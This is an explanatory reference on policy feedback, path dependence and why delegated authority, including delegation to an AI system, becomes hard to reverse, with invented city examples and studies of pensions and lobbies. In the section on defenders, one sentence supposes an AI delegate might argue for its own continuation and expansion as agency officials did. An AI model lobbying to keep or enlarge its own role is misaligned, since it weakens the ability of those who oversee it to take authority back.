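# Why delegated authority becomes hard to take back: policy feedback, reliance interests and delegation to AI

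## Delegation, policy feedback and the cost of taking authority back

Delegation means giving another body or system, the delegate, the authority to make certain decisions while keeping the legal power to take that authority back. Legislatures delegate the writing of detailed rules to agencies, governments delegate interest rate decisions to central banks, and groups of states delegate some of their disputes to international courts. Public bodies can also delegate to a contractor or an AI system. A later majority could end many of these arrangements with an ordinary vote, but policy feedback theory, a branch of political science, offers reasons why it might not be willing to.

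A hypothetical city pays a rent supplement to poor households, and caseworkers in its housing office read the applications and decide who qualifies. The council then passes an ordinance that hands these decisions to an independent agency with its own staff and board. One clause allows the council to end the arrangement at any time by a simple majority, which is 11 of its 21 votes. In a second version of the example, the council hands the decisions to an AI system instead, which a private supplier runs under contract. The software checks each application against the city's records and returns a yes or a no. The clause about ending the arrangement is the same in both versions.

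Reversal means ending the delegation and returning the function to its original holder or having it done some other way. Here, that would most likely mean caseworkers deciding on rent supplements again. Replacing one software supplier with another is not a reversal, because the city still does not decide for itself. A city might have five suppliers bidding for its business and still have no practical way to return the decisions to its own housing office.

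The clause gives the council the same legal power in year ten as in year one, so the ordinance alone does not show how much harder that power has become to use. In year one the caseworkers are still on the payroll and still know the rules. By year ten most of them have retired or moved to other work, the files are in the delegate's format, local advice charities have trained their volunteers in the delegate's procedures, and landlords sign leases relying on its letters. These changes all add to the reversal cost, which is the expense, disruption, lost votes and legal obstacles that a reversal would bring for those who decide on it.

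### Policies as causes

The idea that a policy can change the politics around it predates policy feedback theory. Schattschneider (1935) remarked that "new policies create a new politics" in *Politics, pressures and the tariff*, a study of pressure groups in the American tariff revision of 1929–1930. A duty on imported glass shows what this could mean. Domestic glassmakers know they would lose if the duty were removed, so they have a reason to defend it. Shoppers who pay more for a window are scattered and much less likely to blame trade policy for the price.

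For decades political scientists studied policy mainly as the result of elections, lobbies and institutions. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993), a long review of four books on welfare states and economic institutions, brought together scattered research on policy feedback, the effect of existing policies on later politics. Pierson argued that this feedback works through two mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they provide information and cues that people use to work out what is going on and whose side they are on. Either mechanism can act on government officials, interest groups or the public.

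Resources and incentives are the more familiar half of policy feedback. One of the cases in Pierson's essay is itself a delegation. Some countries, including Sweden, gave trade unions authority over unemployment funds, which gave workers a private reason to join a union. Pierson cites a comparison by Bo Rothstein, who found that membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level in the countries that had chosen this design. The unions therefore gained considerably more power than lawmakers had formally granted them when they assigned the funds.

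Policy feedback also affects officials, through the administrative machinery they inherit. When the Depression came, Britain had offices that were good at paying unemployment benefit, and it found expanding benefit easier than building a new system of public works. Sweden already had public works programmes and could build on those. Pierson thought the evidence of feedback was weakest for officials, however, and argued that it should matter only where a task calls for specialised skills, because general competence moves easily from one task to another.

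A policy can become hard to reverse even without a lobby to defend it, because undoing it would upset commitments that the wider public has made in response. American housing and transport policy after the Second World War encouraged enormous private investment in suburbs. The resulting pattern of homes, jobs and roads then limited politicians' choices on issues as different as energy and school desegregation.

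The half about information is less obvious and bears more directly on delegation. Following the political scientist Douglas Arnold, Pierson named two conditions for the public to react to a policy. Its effect must be visible, so that people notice an outcome and wonder about its cause. It must also be traceable, so that they can connect the outcome to a government decision and that decision to somebody they can reward or punish. Politicians have some control over both. Indexation, under which benefits rise by formula instead of by annual vote, appeals to them partly because no individual has to take responsibility for the result.

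Delegation can also hide who is responsible for a decision. A household in the invented city will notice that its rent supplement has stopped, but it will probably blame the agency or "the computer", and it may never think of the councillors who chose the delegate six years earlier. This gives councillors a reason to leave the arrangement alone, since they would be blamed for every unpopular refusal if they took the authority back. Public attention can also harm an agency. NASA's supporters hoped that crewed shuttle flights would keep the space programme in the public eye and so build support for it, but after the Challenger disaster the same attention badly damaged the agency's reputation.

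Pierson acknowledged that nobody knew how often such feedback occurs. Most of the evidence he reviewed consisted of persuasive single cases, and he warned that it is "too easy to let a label substitute for an argument". Feedback can also be self-undermining, meaning that a policy weakens its own support. New American regulation around 1970 applied to many industries at once, and one result was that firms which had never had much in common organised together against it. A later study, *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, surveyed a panel of Americans about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, and found that political influences competed with the effects of the law itself. It argues that partisanship and distrust of government can cancel out feedback, and that people respond to a policy's burdens as well as its benefits.

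So the theory identifies things to look for in year ten, but it does not prove that they must be there.

### A simple accounting

It helps to have a way of adding these things up. The one that follows is this reference's own, not Pierson's, and it is deliberately crude. Let G be the gain that the deciders expect from a reversal, S the switching cost and P the political cost. They choose reversal when

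G > S + P.

For the council, G covers whatever a majority hopes to gain by ending the delegation, such as fewer wrong refusals, money saved on the contract and the gratitude of voters who dislike the delegate. S covers the changeover itself. The city has to hire and train caseworkers, convert the files, run both systems side by side for some months and correct the mistakes made along the way. P covers the political losses to the councillors, including lost votes, angry allies and council time that they wanted for something else. S and P together make up the reversal cost.

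In an invented example, the council expects a gain of 6 from reversal in year one, when S is 2 and P is 1, and the motion passes comfortably. In year ten the expected gain is still 6, but S has risen to 5 and P to 3. The motion fails, or more likely nobody proposes it, even though the ordinance is unchanged and the councillors may all prefer to have their housing office back.

A dependent constituency, meaning a group that gains from the arrangement and can act politically to defend it, raises P. Settled expectations also raise P, because people who planned around the arrangement will feel cheated and can sometimes go to court. Specific investments, which keep their value only while the arrangement lasts, raise S, as does capacity loss, the decline of the skills, staff and systems that the city would need to do the job itself. If a court orders the city to compensate somebody, that adds to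 S, but if it forbids the reversal outright, no value of G is large enough. Under increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step more attractive than the alternatives, the cost of reversal also rises over time, and Pierson (2000) held that some courses of action can become "almost impossible to reverse".

Of the two mechanisms from 1993, resources and incentives act mostly on S and P. Information also acts on G, because G is the gain the deciders expect. If councillors never hear about wrong refusals, they will see little to gain from ending the arrangement, however bad it has become.

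Votes and money have no fixed exchange rate, so the numbers in the sum are only illustrative. Lost capacity is also easy to count twice. The one-off expense of rebuilding the housing office belongs in S, while a lasting drop in the quality of its decisions belongs in G, as a smaller gain. The terms reflect the interests of the people who vote on the reversal, which may differ from the city's. A reversal that would greatly benefit residents can fail because seven councillors would lose their seats.

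Timing also works against reversal. Pierson observed that politicians like policies whose benefits come early and whose costs come late, but a reversal usually has its costs first. The hiring, confusion and protests come in the first year, and the better decisions come later, perhaps after the next election, when somebody else may take the credit.

### What counts as entrenchment

An arrangement is entrenched when it has become hard to undo, whether or not the law protects it. Its reversal cost has grown until gains that would once have justified undoing it no longer do. Entrenchment is a matter of degree. *Entrenchment* (Starr, 2019), a history of the struggle over concentrated wealth and power, covers changes that are hard to reverse but are sometimes overturned.

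Lawyers have mostly used the word "entrenchment" more narrowly. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point out that American courts and scholars worry about formal entrenchment, such as a statute that declares itself unrepealable or a voting rule rigged in favour of incumbents, but pay little attention to functional entrenchment, which achieves the same result by political means. Their plainest example is Social Security, the federal pension programme. The defenders it has gained, rather than any legal barrier, protect it from repeal, much as Franklin Roosevelt intended when he said that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

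Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition in Washington that has won strict climate rules and expects to lose power soon. It could seek a constitutional amendment, create tradeable emission permits whose holders would fight to keep the scheme, or give broad authority to a sympathetic body such as the Environmental Protection Agency, an arrangement that might be harder for later politicians to change than an ordinary policy. They treat delegation and the other two options as more or less interchangeable ways to make the rules last. But delegated authority can also become hard to take back without anyone intending it. The councillors in the invented city wrote the easiest exit clause they could think of, in good faith, and may still find in year ten that they cannot afford to use it.

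We can learn very little from the mere fact that an arrangement has lasted, because several quite different situations look the same from outside. In the best case, the arrangement works well. The agency decides quickly and fairly, G is close to zero or negative, and the council keeps the agency because it is satisfied. To distinguish this from entrenchment, we have to ask what would happen if the service got worse. If the council would then drop the agency without much trouble, the agency has lasted because the council was satisfied. Satisfaction and entrenchment can also occur together, since a delegate that performs well for ten years gives everyone good reason to build their plans around it, which becomes a problem only if its performance slips.

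A supermajority rule makes reversal harder in a different way. Suppose the ordinance had required two-thirds of the council to end the delegation, 14 votes instead of 11. Levinson and Sachs would call this formal entrenchment. It would make reversal harder from the first day, before anyone had come to depend on the delegation, because more councillors would have to agree. Reversal itself would be no more disruptive, so if 14 councillors wanted the old housing office back in the second year, they could restore it easily. Under entrenchment through feedback, 11 votes remain enough, but voting for reversal becomes harder as people come to depend on the delegation. An arrangement can have both kinds of protection, and it then takes some work to tell which one is keeping it in place.

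The hardest case to distinguish from lock-in is an arrangement that nobody has reviewed. G might be large and the reversal cost small, and the delegation continues because no councillor has compared the two. A serious review would settle the question, since a delegation that continues only through neglect should end soon after one. Without a review, the absence of debate is poor evidence either way. Pierson noted that a locked-in policy tends to drop out of politics because the alternatives stop looking plausible and nobody argues for them. The minutes of a council that has given up on replacing its rent-supplement agency would therefore look the same as those of a council that has forgotten about the agency.

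## Increasing returns: why reversal can become costlier with time

In the invented city, the switching cost of a reversal was assumed to rise from 2 to 5 in ten years, and the political cost from 1 to 3. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) gives a general reason to expect such increases, drawn from economists' work on why some technologies win a market and then keep it.

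Under increasing returns, each step in one direction makes the next one easier, so a small lead can grow instead of fading. Most economic reasoning assumes the opposite, that each step away from the balance point makes the next one harder. When oil becomes expensive, for example, drivers use less of it, companies look for new fields, and the price comes back down.

Pierson wanted the term "path dependence" to refer only to processes with increasing returns. Many social scientists used it for any case in which earlier events affect later ones, which covers nearly everything. He preferred the political scientist Margaret Levi's definition, that path dependence has to mean that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". Levi thought a tree was a better image than a path, because a climber can get from one branch to another but tends to follow the one she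 started on.

### The urn

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either two-thirds or one-third. If the urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, drawing a red ball moves the share from 50 per cent to only about 50.05 per cent. So the share settles, but nobody can predict where. It could end at 99 per cent red or at 3 per cent, and filling the urn a hundred times would probably give a hundred different results.

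Now suppose someone who dislikes the trend may add red balls by hand. Raising the red share from a half to three-quarters takes two extra balls at the very start, but 1,000 once the urn holds 1,000 balls, evenly divided. Their right to add balls and the rules of the draw haven't changed, but the same shift now takes 500 times as many balls. The councillors with their easy exit clause are in roughly the same position in year ten.

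Brian Arthur, the economist whose work Pierson relied on most, listed four properties of processes with increasing returns. Their results are hard to predict. They become harder to shift as they go on. Early accidents do not average out, because each one feeds into later choices. And the process can settle on a result that is worse in the long run than an alternative that was passed over. A city could therefore end up with a poor way of deciding rent supplements even though each step looked sensible when the council took it.

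The order of the draws makes no difference to the urn, as Page (2006) pointed out in *Path Dependence*, although Pierson said that the urn shows how crucial sequence is. Three reds followed by a black leave four red balls and two black ones, and so does a black followed by three reds. Each run has a one in twenty chance. The number of balls of each colour drawn matters, and so does how full the urn already is when somebody tries to interfere. The urn is a poor guide to real institutions in this respect, because they are usually more sensitive to order. A city that dismisses its caseworkers and then discovers serious faults in the delegate's decisions is worse off than one that discovers the faults while the caseworkers are still there.

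### Where the extra ball comes from

The urn model assumes its rule for adding balls, but in the world something has to cause increasing returns. Arthur named four conditions under which a technology is likely to have them. The economic historian Douglass North argued that all four also apply to institutions, and Pierson built on his argument.

Set-up costs are the plainest of the four. The city pays once to convert its files, write the contract and connect the delegate to its records, and every later decision spreads that expense more thinly. Any alternative has to begin by paying set-up costs of its own. (Pierson avoided the usual phrase "sunk costs" for this, because the earlier spending is still yielding benefits.)

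People learn an arrangement by using it. Charity volunteers and landlords get quicker at dealing with the delegate, and its staff find better ways of doing the job. None of this knowledge transfers fully to another arrangement, so the one in use keeps improving relative to untried alternatives.

With coordination effects, each user gains when others choose the same thing. Railways show how long these effects can last. According to *Path Dependence*, an entry on a website for economic historians, no gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use, yet George Stephenson's gauge survives. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so whichever a railway replaces has to fit the other. Something similar could happen to a city whose payment software, case files and appeal forms all follow the delegate's format. The city will eventually replace each of them, but rarely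 all at once, so each replacement would have to fit the parts that remain.

Arthur called his remaining condition adaptive expectations. People try to back the option they think others will back, which helps it win. A software firm that expects every town to delegate its housing decisions will not write tools for caseworkers, so towns that want to keep the decisions will find that nobody sells the tools.

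North summarised how people adapt by saying that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. He thought the effect was stronger where many institutions and organisations had grown up around one another than for any one of them alone.

Where these conditions are weak, reversal should not get much harder with time. Suppose the same city pays an outside lawyer to rule on a few parking appeals each month. The arrangement is trivial to set up, nobody else has to use the same lawyer, and there is little to learn. Taking the job back should be about as easy in year ten as in year one. If it turned out to be hard, the cause would have to be something not on Arthur's list.

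### Why politics is a likely place for it

Pierson argued that increasing returns should be at least as common in politics as in markets, citing four features of political life.

Politics depends on collective action. Someone with an unpleasant boss can look for another job on her own, but someone with a complaint against an agency usually needs other people to complain too, and whether it is worth her while depends on how many she expects to join. Groups are hard to start but tend to last. Pierson cited a count by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 58 she found, 40 dated from before 1900, and 19 of those 40 had stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years. The count is good evidence that large groups persist but weaker evidence for why, since some may have lasted because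 each new generation liked what they offered.

Many political institutions also bind everyone, including people who dislike them. Unlike a customer, a dissatisfied claimant generally cannot leave. People instead adapt their skills, contacts and plans to the existing rules, and the more they adapt, the more they would lose if the rules changed.

Those who hold political authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, a mechanism that neither Arthur nor North listed. An agency that began by deciding individual claims might gain the power to write the eligibility guidance, and then the power to decide which records the council may see. Pierson thought that small differences in power could widen in this way until the weaker side no longer expected to gain from open conflict and gave it up, which to an observer would look like contentment.

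Finally, politics is opaque. A firm can judge its performance by prices and profits, while a council has complaints and a few statistics, and a long chain of causes separates its decisions from anything residents notice. When feedback is this unclear, people tend to accept information that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest, so their beliefs become path dependent as well. In the earlier accounting, opacity lowers G, while the other three features mostly raise S and P.

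These are reasons to expect increasing returns to be common in politics, but they do not measure how common they are. Pierson accepted that not every part of political life has them.

### Why the mistakes last

A bad path would matter less if people soon left it. Economists expect competition and learning to correct such mistakes in markets. A badly run firm loses customers to a better one, or its managers see what has gone wrong and reorganise. Pierson thought both correctives were much weaker in politics. The city has no rival agency to take over its claimants when the present one performs badly. Learning is hard for the reasons just given, and even a council that knows what went wrong still has to pay for the change.

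Politicians' short time horizons make reversal harder still. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term shortfall in Social Security. Stockman replied that he had no interest in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Reversals suffer from the same attitude because their disadvantages come before their benefits. Pierson mentioned one possible remedy, which is itself a form of delegation. An independent central bank may lengthen the horizon of monetary policy by giving the decisions to people who worry less about the next election. But the politicians who decide whether to keep the bank independent still face regular elections.

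The remaining obstacle is a bias towards the status quo, which people often build into institutions on purpose. The political scientist Terry Moe observed that politicians, knowing their rivals may soon be in charge, often protect an agency by creating structures that they cannot control themselves. In other cases they give up control to make a promise more credible, as when a monarch reassures people with property to lose by accepting parliamentary control over taxes. Unanimity rules in the European Union and the supermajorities needed to amend the American constitution are strong forms of this bias. The invented council's simple-majority clause makes it an easy case, and many real delegations would start with higher barriers.

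### Forty offices

People can be stuck with an arrangement that all of them would like to leave. In a hypothetical case, forty towns each have a housing office, all forty offices use the same delegated system to decide on rent supplements, and no authority oversees them all. An office using the delegated system gets a yearly benefit of 8, plus 0.1 for every office that uses it, while an office that decides for itself gets 10, plus 0.1 for every office that does the same. The 0.1 represents benefits such as shared training, common forms and staff who can move between towns.

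When all forty offices use the delegated system, each gets 8 + 4 = 12. If all forty went back to the old way, each would get 10 + 4 = 14, but an office that goes back alone gets only 10.1.

| Offices that have left | Each office that left gets | Each office that stayed gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 21 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 14.0 | – |

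Each member of a group that leaves together gets 10 plus a tenth of the group's size, so members of a group of 20 would get 12, the same as they get now. More than 20 must therefore leave at once to be sure of doing better, whatever the others do. Every housing officer in the region may know that each would get 14 if they all left, and still be right to stay if they can't count on enough others to leave.

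The forty offices could have got into this position reasonably. Perhaps the delegated system was once worth 11 plus the extra, so that each office got 15, and its quality has since declined. If the old way still offers 10, no office gains by leaving alone until the delegated system's basic worth falls below 6.1. Between 10 and 6.1, the service is worse than the old one but every office stays, which is entrenchment by the earlier test.

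As long as thirty or fewer offices use the delegated system, any one of them gains by going back to the old way on its own. Once more than thirty use it, that is no longer true. A town with doubts about the system would therefore do well to raise them while the others are still deciding.

### Would somebody not fix it?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, criticised this kind of reasoning, and their criticism applies directly to the forty offices. They pointed out that people use "path dependence" for very different situations. A man who happens to part his hair on the left may do so for life without harm. A buyer may choose a machine that later turns out to be the worse one, though nobody could have known. Neither case involves an avoidable mistake. The interesting claim is that people get stuck with a mistake that somebody could have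 recognised and corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis thought such mistakes were rare because people can make money by correcting them.

In an example of Arthur's, the first buyer gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. He chooses A, and so does everyone after him, because A becomes more valuable as more people use it. But B's value would rise faster with use, and once there were more than thirty users, B would have been better for all of them. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that buyers who know these figures and expect a large market will all choose B from the start. Even if buyers are short-sighted, the owner of B can sell cheaply to the first few and earn the money back from the rest.

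The forty offices look much less trapped after this. In the table, once ten have left, every office gets 11, and an eleventh would get 11.1 by leaving. From then on the others have a reason to follow one at a time, without any agreement, so somebody only has to get the first ten out. Paying each of them the difference between leaving and staying at the moment it leaves would cost 1.9 for the first, 1.7 for the second and so on down to 0.1 for the tenth. That is 10 in total, or a little more to settle any doubt. If the rest follow quickly, the offices together gain 80 a year. A supplier of casework tools that could collect even a quarter of that gain, or 20 a year, would have good reason to make the payments.

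Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the cases that made the theory famous. One was the claim that the Betamax video format was better than VHS and lost by bad luck. Betamax reached the market first and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months of its American launch, chiefly because its larger cassette could record for longer. Liebowitz and Margolis read this as a market changing paths quite easily. They found the story of the inferior QWERTY keyboard just as doubtful. In a later encyclopedia entry, available from FindLaw, they reported that August Dvorak, who invented the rival Dvorak keyboard, had supervised a much-quoted Navy study in its favour.

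Pierson replied that the argument had considerable merit for firms choosing between products but little to do with institutions. Nobody can patent a better housing agency or sell shares in the gains from replacing a bad one, so the entrepreneur who would rescue the forty offices may never appear. Even in the economy, many of the benefits go to people other than the investor, as when a cluster of firms attracts skilled workers whom all of them can hire. He also thought it a mistake to consider only avoidable errors. That may be the right standard for policy advice, but anyone explaining why a country ended up with its present institutions has to count the unavoidable ones as well.

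On politics the two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. In the encyclopedia entry, Liebowitz and Margolis conceded that where people cannot make voluntary deals, poor solutions "might have considerable permanence". But they also had some evidence against lock-in. When American states passed laws creating limited liability companies, their statutes tended to become alike, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one, as the theory might have led one to expect. Lock-in may always have been unlikely here, because a few paragraphs of company law are easy to rewrite. However, a defender of the theory ought to make that argument before seeing the result.

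### When a government can order the jump

Pierson conceded in a footnote that a government can force people to do together what they would never manage separately. His example was Britain's shift to metric units. A shopkeeper gains little by being the only one to sell in kilograms, but the government could get everyone to change at the same time. A national law could likewise close the delegated system at all forty offices on a fixed date, and each office would go from 12 to 14.

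He warned against making too much of this, because going metric was cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. Suppose instead that each office has to make a one-time payment of 3 to go back to deciding for itself. The forty offices pay 120 and gain 80 a year, so the change pays for itself in eighteen months. A minister who expects to leave office in twelve months would see only 80 of the gains against a cost of 120, and may well leave the change to a successor. If the offices have lost their caseworkers and the cost is 30 each, the total is 1,200 and the change takes fifteen years to pay for itself. In both cases the law gets the offices to move together, but it does not reduce the cost of switching.

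Of the obstacles to reversal, coordination by itself is probably the easiest to overcome, at least where some authority has power over all the users. Where there is no such authority, as in many arrangements between states, it may be one of the hardest.

### Stability and change

Another objection is that the theory explains stability better than change. The ratio in the urn settles and then barely changes, whereas societies keep changing. Pierson credited this objection to the political scientist Kathleen Thelen and called it "sensible and useful". He replied that he had never claimed that arrangements become permanently fixed. In his view, they keep changing within limits until something erodes or overwhelms the process that holds them in place. He agreed with Thelen and the sociologist James Mahoney that anyone who can identify this process has a good idea of what might end it.

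The answer is reasonable, but it could explain away almost any result, since one can always attribute an arrangement's survival to strong feedback and its end to something that disrupted the feedback. To avoid this, researchers have to name the process in advance. For example, if shared forms keep the forty offices together, a tool that makes old and new files interchangeable should weaken the arrangement. If the offices adopt the tool and the arrangement doesn't weaken, the explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete. Pierson admitted that such tests are difficult, because whole countries offer few cases and many possible causes. He expected more from subjects such as the formation of interest groups, where researchers can collect many cases.

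The objection also shows that the urn leaves out how much a delegation can change without being reversed. The council could give claimants a right of appeal, cut the agency's budget, appoint a different sort of person to its board or give it a second task. After ten years of such changes, the agency may be doing work that the original ordinance hardly mentions, and the caseworkers would still be gone. Increasing returns make a delegation harder to reverse, but they do much less to keep it from changing in other ways.

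### Other ways to get stuck

Page argued that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to have a lasting effect. In one of his urn models, drawing a colour never makes it more likely to be drawn again, yet the final mixture still depends on the early draws. In another, drawing any colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, but brown always wins. Page thought the early competition between petrol and electric cars might have been like the second urn. Both technologies had increasing returns, but petrol's were much larger in a mostly rural country, because drivers could carry petrol in a can. He guessed that if that history were repeated a million times, petrol would probably win nearly every time. Increasing returns in a delegation therefore do not prove that a better alternative lost by chance.

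The disagreement is partly about words, since Pierson had defined path dependence as a process with increasing returns, and partly about causes. Page thought that people underrate the ways one choice can interfere with another. In one of his models, a decision maker considers projects one at a time and cannot undo an approval. If the projects can only help one another, the order in which they arrive does not affect the best set. Order can matter only if some projects conflict, usually because they compete for the same money, land, time or attention.

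The forty offices contain a conflict of this kind. Each office that joined the delegated system also left the old one, which took 0.1 a year from every office still using it. If an office could run both systems at no extra cost, all forty would have kept the old one going, and any of them could have returned to it without loss. The offices stay partly because the system they share is attractive and partly because none can afford to run both.

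American health insurance shows both forces. In Page's summary of research by the political scientist Jacob Hacker, Franklin Roosevelt obtained public pensions in the 1930s but not national health care. Wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but not from offering benefits, so firms short of workers began to offer health insurance. Other workers came to expect it, and more employers provided it. Increasing returns account for some of this. But the wage controls had also blocked the usual way to attract staff, and as the health-care system came to cater to firms, it became worse for people who bought their own insurance.

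## Groups that come to depend on an arrangement

When reformers tried to replace employer health insurance in the United States, employers, insurers and millions of insured workers already had reasons to resist. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell 2012), a review of research on how policies change public behaviour, gives this as one example of an earlier policy shaping the interests that later reformers face.

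People with such reasons count as a dependent constituency only if they can also act on them politically, and many cannot. A family may need the supplement to pay its rent, but if it never votes, complains or joins anything, it adds nothing to P, the political cost of a reversal.

### Where the defenders come from

People who receive a benefit have an obvious reason to defend it, but they seldom organise without help. In the United States, Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, left gaps in its coverage, and the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) offered cheap policies to fill them. Econofact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021) credits these policies with bringing in the association's millions of members. People could join for the insurance without caring about lobbying, so the association avoided the usual problem of each person leaving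 the campaigning to others. It became one of the most powerful lobbies in the country, and it defended Medicare.

Suppliers can have more at stake than beneficiaries. For decades the American government paid banks and other lenders to act as middlemen for federal student loans. The lenders collected large fees and protected them through lobbying and campaign contributions. The financial crisis of 2008 damaged the banks' reputation, and in 2010 supporters of direct government lending used that year's health care legislation to make the switch. This reversed the delegation, because the government took over the lending instead of looking for better banks. Campbell takes the case from work by the political scientist Suzanne Mettler. It suggests that a single crisis may be enough for even a rich constituency to lose its arrangement.

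An arrangement's staff depend on it for their jobs, and their employer can give them the means to defend it. Some American states require school districts to bargain collectively with teachers. The political scientists Patrick Flavin and Michael Hartney found that these laws made teachers more politically active, apparently because their unions mobilised them.

The delegate can also defend the arrangement, sometimes before anyone else is ready to. During the Second World War, Social Security was only a few years old and did not yet have many pensioners to protect it from cuts. The officials who ran it did much to defend it. After the war, they influenced the agenda of the advisory councils that reviewed the programme, and they lobbied Congress and presidents to enlarge it and create Medicare. These officials could speak for the programme because they knew more about it than anyone else, and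 an AI delegate might one day be able to argue for itself on the same grounds.

The arrangement would have different defenders in the two versions of the invented city. An independent agency might have sixty caseworkers and managers who vote locally, talk to journalists and belong to a union. The AI system has a few technicians and a supplier whose owners may live in another country. Fewer local voters would therefore defend the software, though its supplier may have far more money than a caseworkers' union. Opposition to the AI system also shrinks over time. Caseworkers who lost their jobs in year one have a reason to campaign for reversal in year two, but by year ten most of them have retired or found other work.

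### What makes a group effective

People rarely fight over a program when they have little at stake in it. Social Security provides, on average, more than half of older Americans' income, and nearly all the income of the poorest two-fifths. By contrast, the Family and Medical Leave Act gives American workers up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave to care for themselves or a relative. Few can afford to take it, and Campbell reports that no constituency has formed to protect or extend it.

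The distribution of the stakes matters as much as their total. Suppose that reversing the arrangement would save 100,000 residents of the city 10 each per year, or 1,000,000 together, and cost the software supplier 800,000 per year. The city would be better off by 200,000 per year. But few residents would spend an evening at a council meeting to save 10, while the supplier could sensibly spend several hundred thousand on lawyers, lobbyists and advertisements to keep the contract.

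Beneficiaries also have to notice the benefit and know where it comes from. Mettler found that Americans who receive help through tax breaks, such as credits for childcare or college fees, often do not think of it as a government benefit. Two changes to Medicare show how much this can matter. In the late 1980s Congress capped patients' out-of-pocket costs and charged older people for the new protection, with the better-off paying the most. Few patients reached the cap, and many of those who paid most already had private cover, so older people lobbied for repeal and got it. The prescription drug benefit of 2003 soon had defenders because it covered something most older people use, began paying at once and drew most of its money from general taxes.

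People who expect to draw a benefit for the rest of their lives have more reason to campaign for it than students, who have usually graduated by the time any better loan terms arrive. An arrangement also needs some years to gather support. Econofact expected the monthly child payments that Congress created in 2021 to build support and "prove hard to cut back". The payments were large and visible and went to most families with children, but Congress had authorised them only temporarily and let them stop after six months. That may have been too short a time to build support, or the expiry date may have been decisive, since the payments would end unless a majority voted to extend them.

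Organisations affect what people think their interests are. Campbell describes research by Karen Anderson and Julia Lynch on pensioners in Germany and Italy. Those who stayed in their old industry's union tended to oppose pension reform. Those in separate pensioners' unions within a wider confederation were more willing to accept it, partly because their leaders had to balance the interests of workers in many industries.

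How officials treat people can also protect a bad delegate. The political scientist Joe Soss compared American programmes and found that people on cash welfare, whose caseworkers had wide and seemingly arbitrary power over them, came to mistrust government in general and took less part in politics. People on disability insurance, a complicated programme with rules they thought fair, felt that officials listened to them. If the rent-supplement delegate treated applicants arbitrarily, many of them might stop taking part in politics, and the council would hear less about the delegate's mistakes.

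### Why losses count for more

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In a simple version, a gain of x is worth x to a person and a loss of x is worth −λx, where λ is greater than 1. Estimates of λ from many experiments are near 2.

Suppose the delegate in the city wrongly refuses 300 households and wrongly approves 300 others, and that good caseworkers would correct all 600 decisions. Each household in the first group would gain 100 a month and each in the second would lose 100, so the sums cancel out. But if λ is 2, the losses feel like 60,000 a month to the people who bear them, while the gains feel like only 30,000. The losers could also organise much more easily. They already receive the money and can see that a review threatens it, while the wrongly refused households may believe the refusals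 were correct. Even if λ were 1, the council would probably hear more from the losers.

The Vietnam War provides an unusually good test, because the American government used a lottery to decide which young men to draft first. The political scientist Tiffany Davenport found that parents were more likely to vote in 1972 if their sons had drawn numbers that exposed them to the draft. The draw was random, so the two groups of parents should not have differed systematically in any other way. The effect was concentrated in towns that had lost at least one man in the war. Voting records do not show how these parents voted, so we can tell that a threat mobilised them but not what they wanted done about it.

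Older Americans reacted similarly when politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare in the 1980s and 1990s. They wrote to their representatives in much greater numbers, and Campbell found no such surge in any other age group. The letters helped defeat the cuts.

### Two pension reforms

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *“Policy Feedbacks” and Political Change* (Pierson, 1992), which compares the attempts of two conservative governments, Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's, to spend less on pensions. American Social Security was by then almost half a century old. Thatcher's main target, the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS), had begun in 1978 and had hardly started paying out.

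In 1980 a retired American couple could expect public pensions worth on average 66 per cent of their earlier earnings, against 47 per cent in Britain. About 9 per cent of older Americans claimed means-tested top-ups, against 19 per cent in Britain. Americans therefore had more to lose, and they had the AARP to represent them, while British pensioners had only a weak lobby.

Reagan's larger proposals failed quickly. The reform that passed in 1983 contained some real cuts, but Congress presented them carefully. One was a tax on better-off pensioners' benefits, which supporters could describe as a tax or a cut, depending on the audience. Thatcher's government first proposed abolishing SERPS, then settled for shrinking it. The new rules paid 20 per cent of qualifying earnings instead of 25, averaged earnings over a whole working life instead of the best twenty years, and let a surviving spouse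 inherit half the pension instead of all of it. A widow who would have inherited 100 a week under the old rules would get 40 under the new ones, because the pension itself would fall to 80 and she would inherit half. She might get even less once the new averaging took effect.

The comparison fits the idea of a dependent constituency well, but it covers only two countries, which differed in other ways that could explain the result. A British prime minister with a majority can usually get a bill through Parliament, while an American president needs Congress. Private accounts in America would also have made one generation pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself, because current workers' contributions pay for current pensions. Cutting SERPS was expensive even though it was a young scheme without a strong pensioner lobby. The government offered people incentives to move to private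 pensions, and auditors expected the lost revenue to exceed the savings on SERPS by £5.9 billion by 1993. Pierson noted that an analyst needs a case without lock-in to see the effects of lock-in. Britain was such a case, but one case is not enough to separate the effect of the pensioner lobby from the other differences.

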